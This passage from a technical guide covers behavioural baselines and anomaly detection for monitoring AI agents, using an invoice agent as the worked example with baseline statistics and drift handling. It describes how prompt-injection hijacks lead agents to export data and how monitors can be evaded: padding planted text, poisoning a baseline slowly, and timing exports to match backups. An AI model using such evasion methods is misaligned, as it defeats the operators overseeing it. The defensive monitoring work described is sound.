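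Features that ignore content work in any language. Rassul and Rashid trained a classifier on 30 behavioural features from English-language attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office and banking tasks. On Kurdish, Arabic and mixed-language attacks, its F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.997 out of 1. A text filter in the same study flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish prompts. However, every hijack in the classifier's test had triggered one of the researchers' traps, such as a fake tool for exporting all user data. A less obvious hijack that used only real tools would probably be harder to recognise.

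An attacker can still manipulate a feature that ignores the text. Abbasi and colleagues' behavioural features included the length of the tools' responses, and in a hijack the attacker writes part of a response. When they added 1,200 characters to each planted text, the recall of the detector with behavioural features and tool counts fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the padded texts would still hijack an agent. The number of records read would be harder to fake in this way, provided the database counts them, because padding a document doesn't change that number.

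Privacy may determine whether the features can use content, as it did for Salesforce. Zavrak notes that features without content may be the only option when an operator cannot inspect the content. A company that monitors its own agents may have more freedom to use it, but a log full of names, payments and documents would itself be a target for theft.

Hashing arguments is a compromise. Sharif's draft tells operators to minimise personal data and to prefer hashed identifiers where these are enough to link events. If the platform hashes each recipient's address, the detector can still count messages to it and detect a new recipient, but it can't detect that two addresses look alike. Toruk's platform flags a website whose name is within two single-character changes of a trusted one, such as a name with the digit 1 in place of a letter l, so it needs the real names. Hashing also doesn't fully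 anonymise addresses, because someone with a list of likely addresses can hash them all and look for matches, unless the operator adds a secret key to the calculation.

A platform that hosts other companies' agents can therefore reasonably start with counts, times, tool names and hashed targets. Where the customer agrees, it can also include a few readable arguments, such as the domain of an e-mail address.

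### The invoice agent's two features

The worked example uses two content-free features for the invoice agent, database calls per session and records read per session. In a typical session the agent makes eight calls and reads 32 records. About two-thirds of its sessions have between four and 16 calls, and about two-thirds read between 16 and 64 records. The two counts usually rise together, because a complicated invoice requires more calls and each call returns a few records. No session has a count of zero, so a base-2 logarithm works without adding a constant first.

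| Session | Database calls | Records read | log₂ calls | log₂ records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Typical invoice | 8 | 32 | 3 | 5 |
| Complicated invoice | 16 | 64 | 4 | 6 |
| Few calls, many records | 4 | 64 | 2 | 6 |
| Bulk export | 8 | 4,096 | 3 | 12 |

The bulk export has an ordinary number of calls, but its record count is seven doublings above the typical session's. The third session is harder to judge because each of its counts is within the usual range, but it reads 16 records per call where the typical session reads four. A detector that examined the two features separately would not flag it.

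## Building baselines for users, agents and organisations

Reading 4,096 records is extreme for the invoice agent, which usually reads 32, but another agent or employee might do it every week. Before a detector can measure how unusual a session is, the operator has to decide whose past sessions to compare it with.

### Whose history to compare

Suppose the same company also has a reporting agent, which compiles lists of suppliers and usually reads about 4,000 records. The financial controller runs it every week. An accounts clerk has only ever used the invoice agent.

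In session A, someone using the clerk's account requests 4,096 supplier records from the reporting agent. That is normal for the agent but unusual for the clerk, whose password a thief may have stolen. In session B, the controller opens an invoice with the invoice agent, and the agent reads 4,096 records. The agent may be following an instruction planted in the invoice, because reading that many records is unusual for it, though normal for the controller.

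| Baseline | Session A: clerk, reporting agent | Session B: controller, invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| User | Unusual | Normal |
| Agent | Normal | Unusual |
| Organisation | Normal | Normal |
| User-agent pair | No history | Unusual |
| Peer group | Unusual among clerks | Unusual among invoice-checking agents |

User baselines are the traditional choice, and Salesforce uses one for its older account alerts. They detect the use of a stolen password or an employee who starts collecting data before leaving. They miss session B and an insider who has copied data every week since joining.

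An agent baseline pools the sessions of everyone who uses the agent, so it can reveal a hijack or a change to the agent's instructions. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advises customers to establish a baseline for each agent before they turn on anomaly detection, and warns that skipping this step leads to excessive false positives. Baselines are weakest for agents whose job is to move a lot of data, because a thief can use such an agent without changing its behaviour.

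An organisation baseline misses both sessions because the company exports 4,000 supplier records every week. It is more useful for detecting events that are new to the whole company, such as the first export of payroll data. If it includes daily totals, it can also detect an export that a thief spreads over 50 accounts.

A baseline for each user-agent pair is the most specific and makes both sessions stand out, but it needs far more data. If 200 employees and ten agents produce 6,000 sessions a month, each agent averages 600 sessions, each user 30, and each of the 2,000 possible pairs only three. Most pairs would have too little history to estimate a standard deviation, so an operator might keep baselines only for the busiest pairs and, for the rest, just note when a user first tries an agent.

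Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, tested how much a personal history helps, using 12 invented users whose sessions Shavit assembled from recorded AgentDojo runs. One detector compared recent calls with the user's earlier sessions, and another compared them with the current session so far. Each had a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls, so random flagging at the same rate would catch 5% of an attacker's calls. When another person took over partway through a session, the detector using personal history caught 24% of the intruder's calls and the one using the current session caught 12%. For hijacked agents, the figures were 7% and 11%. Personal history therefore helped against a stolen account but hardly at all against a hijack, which added only a few calls to otherwise normal work.

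More baselines create more chances for false alarms. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the ordinary computer systems of a company with 200 employees, not an agent platform. Separate baselines for people, devices, services and programs detected 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When false alarms were limited to ten a day, the baselines detected only 7% of the attacks.

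### How narrow a peer group should be

A peer group can consist of employees with the same job or agents with the same task and tools. Like Huang's clustering of agents, comparison with a peer group can reveal behaviour that has been unusual from the start, such as a clerk's account that has exported supplier records every day since its creation.

The group has to be narrow enough for its members to resemble one another. Some earlier detectors for ordinary computers put all running programs in one class, although a program that displays files does something quite different from one that serves web pages. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An et al., 2026) attributes many false positives to such broad classes and instead profiles each program by name. Similarly, an agent platform would gain little from a "finance agents" group that contained both the invoice agent and the reporting agent.

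Narrower groups don't always help much, however. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) examines attacks on the stored state of agents that people run on their own machines. In that paper, replacing one pooled baseline with a separate baseline for each profile brought only a modest improvement. The separate baselines flagged 20 of the 23 attack runs they could assess, but could not assess another 32, and also flagged seven of 60 ordinary runs.

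An intruder might also try to join a group with looser habits. Sharif's draft therefore requires a recognised authority to sign a record of each group's members, purpose and validity dates. The draft also recommends comparing each agent with its peer group to detect an attacker who slowly shifts one agent's history. This check fails if the attacker has compromised a tool that all the members share, because the whole group will shift together.

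### Credentials and attribution

The operator can build a baseline only for an actor it can identify in the logs. Agents sign in to other systems in several ways, and the name recorded in those systems' logs depends on which method the agent uses.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent running on someone's own computer typically acts with that person's privileges. If an employee uses such an agent, a database records the employee's name for both the employee's queries and the agent's. Suppose the employee reads 30 records a day by hand and the agent reads 3,000 overnight. The combined history makes 3,000 records normal for the employee's account, so a thief with the password could take as many without standing out. Separating the employee's activity from the agent's requires an extra label on every action the agent takes.

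User baselines can't be built from a shared service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. If five agents share the account, the agent baseline describes a mixture of all five.

One agent may also use several accounts. *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from the security vendor Exabeam, describes workflows that sign in to one system with an access key and to another with a service account, so that a single task looks like the work of unrelated actors. Such splits may increase false positives. In Canale's simulation, without the table that linked devices to their owners, each person became two actors with half the evidence each, and the system that combined warning signs raised 64% more false positives.

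Exabeam recommends giving an agent its own account in the company directory where possible, because existing tools can then treat it like any other user. Exabeam sells such tools, but its reasoning is sound. The platform still has to record the agent's user separately.

The account should also outlast any one running copy of the agent. Many companies run agents on Kubernetes, software that starts and stops copies of a program as demand changes. In *Detecting Intent Drift in AI Agents With Runtime Behavioral Data*, Ben Naim (2026) points out that a copy may exist for only a few hours, which is too short to learn its habits. Ben Naim proposes attaching the history to the deployment, the lasting definition from which Kubernetes creates the copies. Ben Naim, whose employer ARMO sells this approach, presents it as an alternative to behavioural baselines, but it is a behavioural baseline for the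 deployment rather than for each copy.

### Mean, median and an intrusion in the history

Once the operator has chosen a unit, the simplest summary of each feature is its mean and standard deviation. For *n* past values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with mean *m*, the standard deviation is

*s* = √(∑ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *m*)² / (*n* − 1))

Squaring gives large deviations a disproportionate influence. This becomes a problem when the history contains an intrusion that nobody noticed.

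Suppose that in nine harmless sessions, the invoice agent read 11, 16, 20, 26, 32, 39, 52, 64 and 91 records. On the base-2 logarithmic scale, these counts are about 3.5, 4, 4.3, 4.7, 5, 5.3, 5.7, 6 and 6.5. In a tenth session, it exports 4,096 records, or 12 on the same scale, without being detected.

The median, the middle value, is less sensitive to such a session. The matching measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD):

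MAD = median of |*x*ᵢ − median(*x*)|

Analysts usually multiply it by 1.48 to make it comparable with a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.

| log₂ records | Nine harmless sessions | With the export added |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | 5.00 | 5.70 |
| Standard deviation | 0.98 | 2.40 |
| Median | 5.00 | 5.15 |
| 1.48 × MAD | 1.04 | 1.26 |

If the detector flags sessions more than three standard deviations above the mean, the export raises its limit from about 245 records to about 7,600, so the thief could repeat the export without raising an alert. With the median and the scaled MAD, the limit rises only from about 280 to about 490 records, and a second export would still raise an alert.

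A longer history also reduces the effect. With 99 harmless sessions of similar spread instead of nine, the export would raise the first limit to only about 400 records. But many users and agents have short histories, and a thief may return many times. Even the median fails once intrusions make up half the history.

If more than half of an agent's sessions have exactly the same value, such as one database call, the MAD is zero. The detector cannot divide by zero, so the operator has to set a minimum spread. Legitimate but rare sessions, such as a large export at the end of each quarter, also have little effect on the median, so they may raise a false alarm every time.

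Sharif's draft specifies the mean and standard deviation of an agent's event rate, and its 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles. The 50th percentile is the median, which gives a detector that follows the draft a robust measure of centre. The detector has no equally robust measure of spread, and in a short history an undetected intrusion may set the 99th percentile. These are general properties of the statistics, and evidence on how much they matter on real agent platforms is lacking.

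### Covariances and stored sessions

A mean and a spread for each feature cannot show which features normally rise together. For that the detector needs a covariance matrix. The covariance of two features *x* and *y*, with means *m*ₓ and *m*ᵧ, is

cov(*x*, *y*) = ∑ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *m*ₓ)(*y*ᵢ − *m*ᵧ) / (*n* − 1)

It is positive when sessions with an unusually high *x* tend to have a high *y* too. Suppose that over a long harmless history the invoice agent's two features have this matrix:

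| | log₂ calls | log₂ records |
|---|---:|---:|
| log₂ calls | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| log₂ records | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The diagonal contains each feature's variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. Because both standard deviations are 1, the covariance of 0.8 is also the correlation, so calls and records tend to rise and fall together. A session with four calls and 64 records departs from this pattern because it is one unit below the mean for calls and one unit above the mean for records.

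A matrix for *d* features contains *d*(*d* + 1)/2 different values to estimate, so two features need three and 30 features need 465. The distance calculation requires the inverse of this matrix, which doesn't exist with 30 features and only 20 past sessions. Shavit dealt with this risk by adding a small constant to each diagonal entry, which makes an inverse possible but doesn't supply the missing information.

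An undetected intrusion distorts the covariances too. If the ten-session history started with a correlation of 0.8, adding an export of 4,096 records in eight calls would reduce it to about 0.3. The detector would then be much less sensitive to sessions with few calls and many records. A robust alternative, the minimum covariance determinant, estimates the covariance matrix from only the most tightly grouped subset of sessions.

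Nearest-neighbour methods store the past sessions themselves instead of a summary. A new session is suspicious if even the most similar stored sessions are far from it. These methods require no assumption about the shape of normal behaviour, but the platform has to keep more data and search it for every new session. If the detector looks only for the single closest session, one undetected intrusion in the stored data can hide an exact repeat, because the two match perfectly. Using the distance to the fifth-closest session prevents this unless the stored data contains at least five records of the intrusion.

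### Daily and weekly rhythms

Baselines for data copying can work better when they account for the hour, because a full database copy that is routine as a backup at two in the morning may be theft at two in the afternoon. In Canale's simulation, every detector that stayed within the alert budget initially missed bulk theft that appeared in only one log. Canale then added baselines for each account, table and hour of the day, and for each flow of copied data. These caught 29 of the 39 missed cases without adding false positives. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts on nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 unusual surges in data copying. Canale designed the added baselines after seeing which attacks had escaped, so they might do less well on new ones.

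Agents can have strong daily patterns of activity. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and reports that the 20 most active agents all posted unevenly over the day. Several concentrated their activity in windows of two to six hours. The agents' schedules also differed, with an average similarity of 0.40, where 1 means identical profiles. A single schedule for all agents would therefore have described most of them poorly.

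Dividing the history by time leaves less data in each part. Sharif's draft recommends a 90-day baseline for long-term comparison, which contains each of the week's 168 hours only 12 or 13 times. If an agent has few sessions, the operator can use broader periods, such as working hours, nights and weekends. Even 90 days includes only about three month-ends and may not include the end of the financial year. The draft's 24-hour short-term baseline would compare a busy Monday morning with a quiet Sunday.

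An intruder who knows when the nightly backup runs can schedule an export for the same time. A baseline for each table would still help if the export reads data that the backup doesn't.

### Agents with several kinds of work

Suppose the company merges the invoice and reporting agents. Half of the merged agent's sessions check invoices and read about 32 records, or 5 on the logarithmic scale. The other half compile reports and read about 2,048 records, or 11. Within each task the standard deviation is 1.

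The overall mean is 8, which corresponds to 256 records, although the agent hardly ever reads that many. The overall variance has two parts:

variance = average variance within tasks + variance between task means

The variance here is 1 + 9 = 10, so the standard deviation is about 3.2. An export of 4,096 records is only about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, and a session with 256 records looks normal. Using the median doesn't solve this, because the large sessions are half of the agent's legitimate work, not a few outliers.

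One remedy is a separate baseline for each task. Bühler and colleagues provide some evidence that tasks have recognisable patterns. They ran a coding agent three times on each of 77 tasks with three models and recorded the commands it ran, the files it used and the computers it contacted. In 92.2% of comparisons, repeated runs of one task were more alike than sets that included a run of another task.

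If the platform has no task labels, it can group similar sessions by clustering or compare each session with its nearest neighbours. But a hijacked invoice check that reads 2,048 records may then look like a normal report. To avoid this, the platform should take the task from the user's original request or from the button or schedule that started the session, before the agent has read any outside material.

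An agent can also have two normal patterns when two versions of it are running at once. Companies often release a new version to a small share of users first, as Ben Naim notes, and the two versions may call different tools. Recording the version with each session lets the operator keep a separate history for each version.

### Whether agents are more predictable than people

Rittinghouse and Huang claim that agents behave more narrowly than people, which is easiest to defend for an agent with one job. An invoice agent with six tools and fixed instructions can take only a limited range of actions, whereas its users also write reports, change jobs and cover for colleagues.

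Exabeam takes a different view of agents in general, saying that two runs of the same workflow may produce completely different sequences of actions. Ben Naim similarly describes agents that look up one record for one prompt and chain three outside services for the next. Both arguments come from vendors, and neither is backed by measurements. People may also be more regular than the comparison implies. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* points out that behavioural analytics for employees relied on fairly stable habits, such as regular hours and a consistent set of applications.

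The best measurement of agents' regularity comes from Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, who ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, making 1,140 runs. Yagubyan compared the order of tools in each pair of runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer sequence)

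If one run searches, reads and sends while another only searches and sends, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87. Agreement on the arguments passed to the tools was lower, at 0.69. Features based on tool names should therefore vary less between runs than those based on arguments. Vague requests reduced the two figures to 0.79 and 0.52.

These results contradict the idea that repeated runs are usually unrelated, at least for short tasks with simulated tools that always returned the same answers. But they measure only variation between runs of the same task. A baseline also has to allow for variation between tasks, which is small for a narrow agent and large for a general assistant. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, since Salesforce describes custom-built agents and its critics mostly describe flexible ones.

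An agent can use its tools in a consistent order and still act at irregular intervals. *Form Without Function* (2026) measured the gaps between actions of the 100 most active long-running agents on Moltbook, a social network. For 99 of them, the standard deviation of the gaps was at least 70% of the mean, which the study classed as irregular. This result may not apply to agents doing very different work, such as checking invoices.

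Evidence about people is even less direct. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) analysed a log of a purchasing process and found that the next step was hardest to predict where people handled approvals and exceptions. After a change to an approval, the uncertainty was 3.19 bits, or about nine equally likely next steps. But companies give exceptions to people because exceptions are irregular, so an agent handling them might be just as hard to predict.

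None of these studies compares people and agents doing the same work. Salesforce's reported reduction in false positives may come only from having more data, because an agent with many users has a longer history than any one of them, and a longer history gives a more reliable baseline. An operator could test this by building user and agent baselines from equal numbers of sessions, setting both to catch the same share of staged intrusions, and counting how many later harmless sessions each one flags.

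## New agents, changed agents and updating the baseline

A new agent has no history. After a week it may have only five sessions, and a mean and standard deviation calculated from so few can misrepresent its usual behavior. The problem returns whenever someone changes the agent, because its old sessions may no longer reflect how it behaves.

### Why a short history causes false alerts

Suppose a feature, such as the logarithm of the number of records read, follows a normal distribution, and the detector flags any session more than three standard deviations above or below the mean. With a very long history, this rule flags 0.27% of harmless sessions.

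With only *n* past sessions, the mean *m* and the standard deviation *s* both contain errors. The error in *m* increases the typical gap between a new session and the mean by a factor of √(1 + 1/*n*). Because *s* is also uncertain, the scaled deviation of a new session *x*,

*t* = (*x* − *m*) / (*s* √(1 + 1/*n*)),

follows a t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. This is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but produces more extreme values, especially when *n* is small. NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a software manual page from the US standards institute, uses the same relationship to calculate the range likely to contain a new observation.

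With a baseline of five sessions, a new session three standard deviations from the mean has a *t* statistic of 3/√1.2, or about 2.74. With four degrees of freedom, about 5% of harmless sessions are even further from the mean.

| Past sessions | Harmless sessions flagged at three standard deviations | Limit that would flag 0.27% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 5.2% | 7.3 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.9% | 4.3 |
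| 20 | 0.9% | 3.5 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 3.2 |
| Very many | 0.27% | 3.0 |

The detector could use the wider limits in the last column, but it would then miss large intrusions. If the invoice agent's first five sessions gave a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 on the base-2 logarithmic scale, the limit would be about 4,900 records, so the export of 4,096 records would not raise an alert.

The rates in the table are averages over many new agents, and some agents get more false alerts than others. About one new agent in ten will by chance have five sessions so similar that *s* is roughly half its true value or less. The three-standard-deviation rule then flags at least about a sixth of that agent's harmless sessions. Using several features raises the false alert rate further. With ten unrelated features, each with its own rule, about 41% of harmless sessions would exceed at least one limit at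 *n* = 5, compared with 2.7% after a long history.

Factories have the same difficulty with control charts, which track measurements from a production process. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, note that a chart whose limits come from a finite sample can perform differently than designed. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021), which studies charts of variance, found that very early false alarms become more likely as the reference data shrinks, and recommended at least 100 reference samples. The figure may not transfer directly from production lines to agents, but it suggests that a handful of sessions is far too few for a baseline.

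A longer history doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how the data are distributed. According to statistics notes from WPI, a US university, a prediction for one new observation depends on the population's distribution, however large the sample. Taking logarithms of skewed counts helps, but the real false-positive rate may still differ from 0.27%.

### Warm-up periods

The simplest remedy is a warm-up period, during which the platform either suppresses alerts about a new agent or marks them as less reliable. NabaOS records an agent's activity for the first 24 hours without raising alerts, on the reasoning that most agents follow a daily routine. According to its documentation, false positives are still expected in the days after learning ends, and the detector misses attacks during the learning period. A single day is also too short to show how activity differs between working days and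 weekends.

Marking alerts for about 14 days, as Salesforce does, is safer because analysts can still examine an extreme session. In either case, the operator can apply fixed limits from the start, such as a maximum number of records per session, since these need no history.

The number of days alone is a poor measure of whether a baseline is ready. A busy support agent may complete 500 sessions on its first day, while an agent that compiles a monthly report will take 20 months to complete 20. An operator could require both a minimum number of days and a minimum number of sessions. With a baseline of 30 sessions, for example, the three-standard-deviation rule flags about 0.6% of harmless sessions.

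A new copy of an existing agent can skip the warm-up if the agent's history belongs to the deployment, as Ben Naim proposes. That doesn't help with the short-lived agents Exabeam describes, which a company creates for one operation and shuts down. They never accumulate enough sessions of their own, so the detector has to use the history of similar agents.

### Borrowing history from a peer group

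The detector can combine the new agent's mean with that of its peer group:

combined mean = *w* × agent mean + (1 − *w*) × peer mean, where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

The constant *k* is the number of sessions after which the agent's own history counts as much as the group's. Suppose a new agent has read an average of 60 records in its first five sessions, its peers average 20, and *k* is 20. The weight *w* is 5/25, or 0.2, so the combined mean is

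0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28 records.

If the agent keeps averaging 60, the combined mean reaches 40 after 20 sessions and 56 after 180. The example uses raw counts for simplicity, but the formula works the same way on logarithms.

The best *k* depends on how alike the peers are. In standard statistical theory, it equals the variance among one agent's sessions divided by the variance among the agents' true means. A *k* of 20 therefore suits a close group, where the standard deviation of the agents' true means is less than a quarter of the standard deviation among one agent's sessions. A looser group needs a smaller *k*, so that each agent's own history outweighs the peer data sooner.

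A poor choice of *k* can make normal behavior look unusual. If the new agent has a legitimate reason to read 60 records, its ordinary sessions will look high against a baseline of 28 until it has built up more history.

Using the peer group's standard deviation can reduce false alerts even if the detector keeps the agent's own mean. At *n* = 5, an accurate group standard deviation reduces the false-positive rate of the three-standard-deviation rule from about 5% to 0.6%, provided the new agent varies as much as its peers. The operator should measure the variation within each agent and average it across the group, because differences between agents would otherwise inflate the standard deviation.

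A deployed system for scoring transactions also pools evidence about entities with little or no history. *PersonaAgent* (2026) reports that the system improved a business metric by about 9% to 14% across four detectors. The improvement is for the whole system, not pooling alone, and the result doesn't concern AI agents.

### Rolling windows and half-lives

An established agent has the opposite problem, since some of its history may be too old to be useful. A rolling window keeps only recent sessions, such as those from the last 30 days, and gives them equal weight. Exponential weighting keeps everything but reduces the influence of older data a little at each update:

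new mean = α*x* + (1 − α) × old mean

Here *x* is the latest value and α is a number between 0 and 1. The half-life, the number of updates after which a value has lost half its weight, is

*h* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − α).

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026), which tests its method in a simulation, uses an α of 0.08 for each user's activity count. This gives a half-life of about eight updates, or eight days with daily updates. The framework compares each count with an average of earlier counts only, so an unusual value cannot raise its own baseline. The 30-day half-life SRI recommended for NIDES corresponds to an α of about 0.023 with daily updates.

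Suppose a new type of invoice permanently raises the invoice agent's average from 32 records to 128, or from 5 to 7 on the logarithmic scale. With a 30-day half-life, the baseline reaches 6 after 30 days and 6.5 after 60. With a 30-day window, it reaches 6 after 15 days and 7 after 30, if the agent is equally busy throughout. But the window drops a legitimate month-end job once it is more than 30 days old.

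Discounting old values quickly brings back the problem of short histories. However long an agent has been running, its baseline is equivalent to one built from (2 − α)/α equally weighted values, which is 24 when α is 0.08. For an agent that runs once a week, even a 30-day half-life leaves the equivalent of only about 12 sessions.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for an agent's first baseline. For later updates, it suggests weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer windows for stable ones. AWS describes this as an update cadence, so "weekly" may mean how often the window moves forward rather than how much history it contains. If the window does contain only a week of history, an agent with one session a day would have a baseline of seven sessions, and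 the three-standard-deviation rule would have a false-positive rate of about 3%.

Microsoft's security product Sentinel profiles users and devices in ordinary computer systems. Microsoft says Sentinel's machine-learning rules typically train for 7 to 21 days, and it lists a separate period for each type of comparison with past behaviour.

| System | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | First baseline for an agent | 2–4 weeks |
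| AWS | Rolling window for an agent under active change | Weekly |
| AWS | Rolling window for a stable agent | Monthly or longer |
| NabaOS | Learning without alerts | 24 hours |
| NabaOS | Counts of tool calls | 1 hour, 24 hours and 7 days |
| Microsoft Sentinel | Training machine-learning rules | Typically 7–21 days |
| Microsoft Sentinel | Burst of similar operations by a user | 7 days |
| Microsoft Sentinel | Action uncommon for a user | 10 days |
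| Microsoft Sentinel | User's first connection from a country | 90 days |
| Microsoft Sentinel | User's first use of an action | 180 days |

Sentinel's periods suggest that an agent platform also needs more than one window. A week may be enough to detect a burst of activity, but checking whether someone has done something before requires a longer record. Even 180 days is too short for an annual task, which would look new every year. These periods are vendors' settings and recommendations, and come without published tests on AI agents.

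### New tools, prompts, models and jobs

Rolling updates suit gradual change, but a new tool or job can suddenly make old sessions irrelevant. AWS notes that model updates and revised prompts can also alter an agent's behaviour, and advises operators to match anomalies with deployment events. This requires a dated record of every change to an agent, and of changes in users' jobs.

The operator can then reset the baseline, which means discarding the old history and starting another warm-up. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict form of reset for new model versions, in which the operator suspends the agent, discards its baseline and recent data, and returns it to service only after it passes a new validation. The system it describes monitors numerical representations of the model's reasoning, which may change completely with a new model. A full reset seems excessive for a feature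 such as records read, because checking an invoice requires much the same records whichever model does it.

Splitting the baseline preserves more of the history. The detector starts a new record for the new version but keeps the old one, and combines them with the same formula as for a peer group. The old version's mean replaces the peer mean, and its influence fades as the new version completes more sessions. The operator can also split only the features that the change should affect. If the invoice agent gains a currency converter, its mix of tools will change, but how often it e-mails outsiders should not. When a clerk becomes financial controller, the platform can immediately compare the clerk's account with those of other controllers and start a new personal history.

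A recorded change to an agent doesn't necessarily explain all the unusual behaviour that follows it. Hirschberg's *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection* (2026), a guide from the security vendor ARMO, recommends checking whether a change in behaviour matches a recorded change, whether the agent's other habits have stayed the same, and whether its use of computing resources is still in its usual range. In one of his examples, developers revise an agent's prompt, and two hours later the agent takes on a set of permissions it has never used before. The timing matches the recorded change, but a new prompt doesn't normally require new permissions, so an analyst should investigate.

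Some changes are never recorded. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that the provider of a hosted model can alter it without changing its version or address. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

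Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied a working AI job interviewer between March and August 2026. Human reviewers rated 2,611 of its interviews. The company's records contained three releases that could affect the agent's behaviour, but the ratings also shifted substantially between releases. After about five weeks, the uncertainty from these unrecorded shifts was as large as the biggest difference they observed around a release. They call this estimate imprecise because it depends on a few sudden shifts. The ratings measured interview quality, so a baseline of tool calls or records might go out of date faster or more slowly.

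An operator can look for unrecorded model changes by running the same few test tasks every day and comparing the tool calls. The operator can also compare agents that use the same model. If 40 of them all begin making more calls on the same day, a model update is a more likely cause than 40 separate hijacks. The platform should therefore record which model each agent uses, even when the provider doesn't reveal the exact version.

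### Drift or a single anomaly

Drift is a lasting change in normal behaviour, whereas after a one-off anomaly the agent returns to its usual behaviour. The baseline should not change if the invoice agent exports 4,096 records once and then goes back to reading about 32. It should be updated if the agent's sessions settle at about 64 records after the company starts receiving longer invoices.

The detector can find small lasting changes by averaging several sessions. A session with 64 records, or 6 on the logarithmic scale, is only one standard deviation above the invoice agent's mean of 5. An average of 6 over nine consecutive sessions is much harder to attribute to chance. If the sessions are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√9, or about 0.33, so an average of 6 is three standard deviations above the old mean.

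This test shows that behaviour has changed, but not that the change is legitimate. A thief who copies records every day also produces a lasting change. The operator therefore needs an explanation, such as a recorded release or confirmation from the agent's owner, before accepting the new level as normal.

Baselines need some updates, as AWS warns that one frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. Canale found that simulated launches, reorganisations and holidays did not change which detectors performed best, but all of the detectors may still have raised extra false alerts.

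### Safeguards for a baseline that keeps learning

Gradual misuse can shift a baseline that keeps updating. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes this as a weakness of statistical baselines in general. To limit it, the operator can control which sessions enter the baseline and how much they change it.

Sessions that raise an alert should stay out of the baseline until an analyst has cleared them. By contrast, NabaOS adds each new tool or file path to the agent's known set on its first use. This avoids repeated false alerts about a legitimate tool, but later uses raise no alert of this type even if nobody has examined the first. A safer design would add the tool only after a person had approved it.

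If nobody reviews the alerts, excluding flagged sessions stops the baseline from adapting to legitimate change. It also makes normal behaviour look narrower than it is, because some of the excluded sessions are extreme but harmless. For a normal distribution, excluding everything beyond three standard deviations reduces the measured spread by less than 2%, while excluding everything beyond two reduces it by about 12% at the first update and by more later. Analysts should therefore return cleared sessions to the history.

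A cap limits the effect of each session that enters the baseline. Before updating the mean, the detector can replace any value more than three standard deviations from it with the value at that limit. With an α of 0.08, no single session can then move the mean by more than 0.24 standard deviations. A second cap can limit the total movement over a month. If the invoice agent's mean may rise by no more than half a standard deviation without approval, its typical number of records can increase by only about 41%. If a legitimate new task exceeds this cap, the operator can approve the change and split the baseline.

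The operator should also keep a fixed reference copy of the baseline from a period that analysts have checked, and regularly compare the current baseline with it, because many small updates that each look harmless may add up to a large difference. For the invoice agent, a rise of one standard deviation since the reference date means the typical session now reads twice as many records, which is enough to justify asking the agent's owner why. After an approved change, the operator saves a new reference but keeps the old one. *PersonaAgent* uses a similar arrangement for releases of its stored behavioural profiles, and can restore the complete previous version if monitoring finds a problem.

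An operator can also test each baseline update before it takes effect. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a drift detector for AI agents that compares prompts with a set of reference examples. When user feedback on alerts leads to a revised set, the system evaluates both sets so that the update doesn't make detection worse unnoticed. Its test set contains 100 synthetic prompts, so the method still needs testing on real traffic. On an agent platform, the operator could score the same harmless sessions and staged intrusions against the old and new baselines, and reject the update if the detector misses more intrusions with the new one.

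Finally, the detector can subtract the change in the peer group's mean from the change in the agent's mean. Suppose the invoice agent's mean has risen by 1 on the log scale since the reference date, while the mean of similar agents has risen by 0.8. Most of the rise probably has a common cause, such as longer invoices or a new model. If the other agents have not changed at all, the whole rise needs an explanation specific to the invoice agent.

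## Computing the distance from a baseline

With a baseline in place, the detector has to convert the gap between a new session and that baseline into one anomaly score. Suppose the company now has the invoice agent check invoices in batches, and several hundred sessions have produced this new baseline:

| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Database calls | 20 | 4 |
| Records read | 200 | 40 |

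The number of calls and the number of records read in a session have a correlation of 0.9, because each extra call normally returns about ten more records. Both counts are spread evenly around their means, so they don't need a log transform. Two new sessions each read 280 records, one with 28 calls and the other with 12.

### Standardised Euclidean distance

A z-score expresses the deviation of one feature in standard deviations:

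*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Here *x* is the session's value, *m* the baseline mean and *s* the baseline standard deviation. The z-score for records is (280 − 200)/40 = 2 in both sessions. The z-score for calls is 2 in the session with 28 calls and −2 in the session with 12. About 5% of values from a normal distribution are at least two standard deviations from the mean, so none of these z-scores is alarming.

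The obvious way to combine features is the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance from the mean. As with k-means, the detector has to rescale the features first, because on the raw counts records would account for 99% of the squared distance. Using z-scores gives the features equal weight:

distance = √(*z*₁² + *z*₂² + … + *z*_d²)

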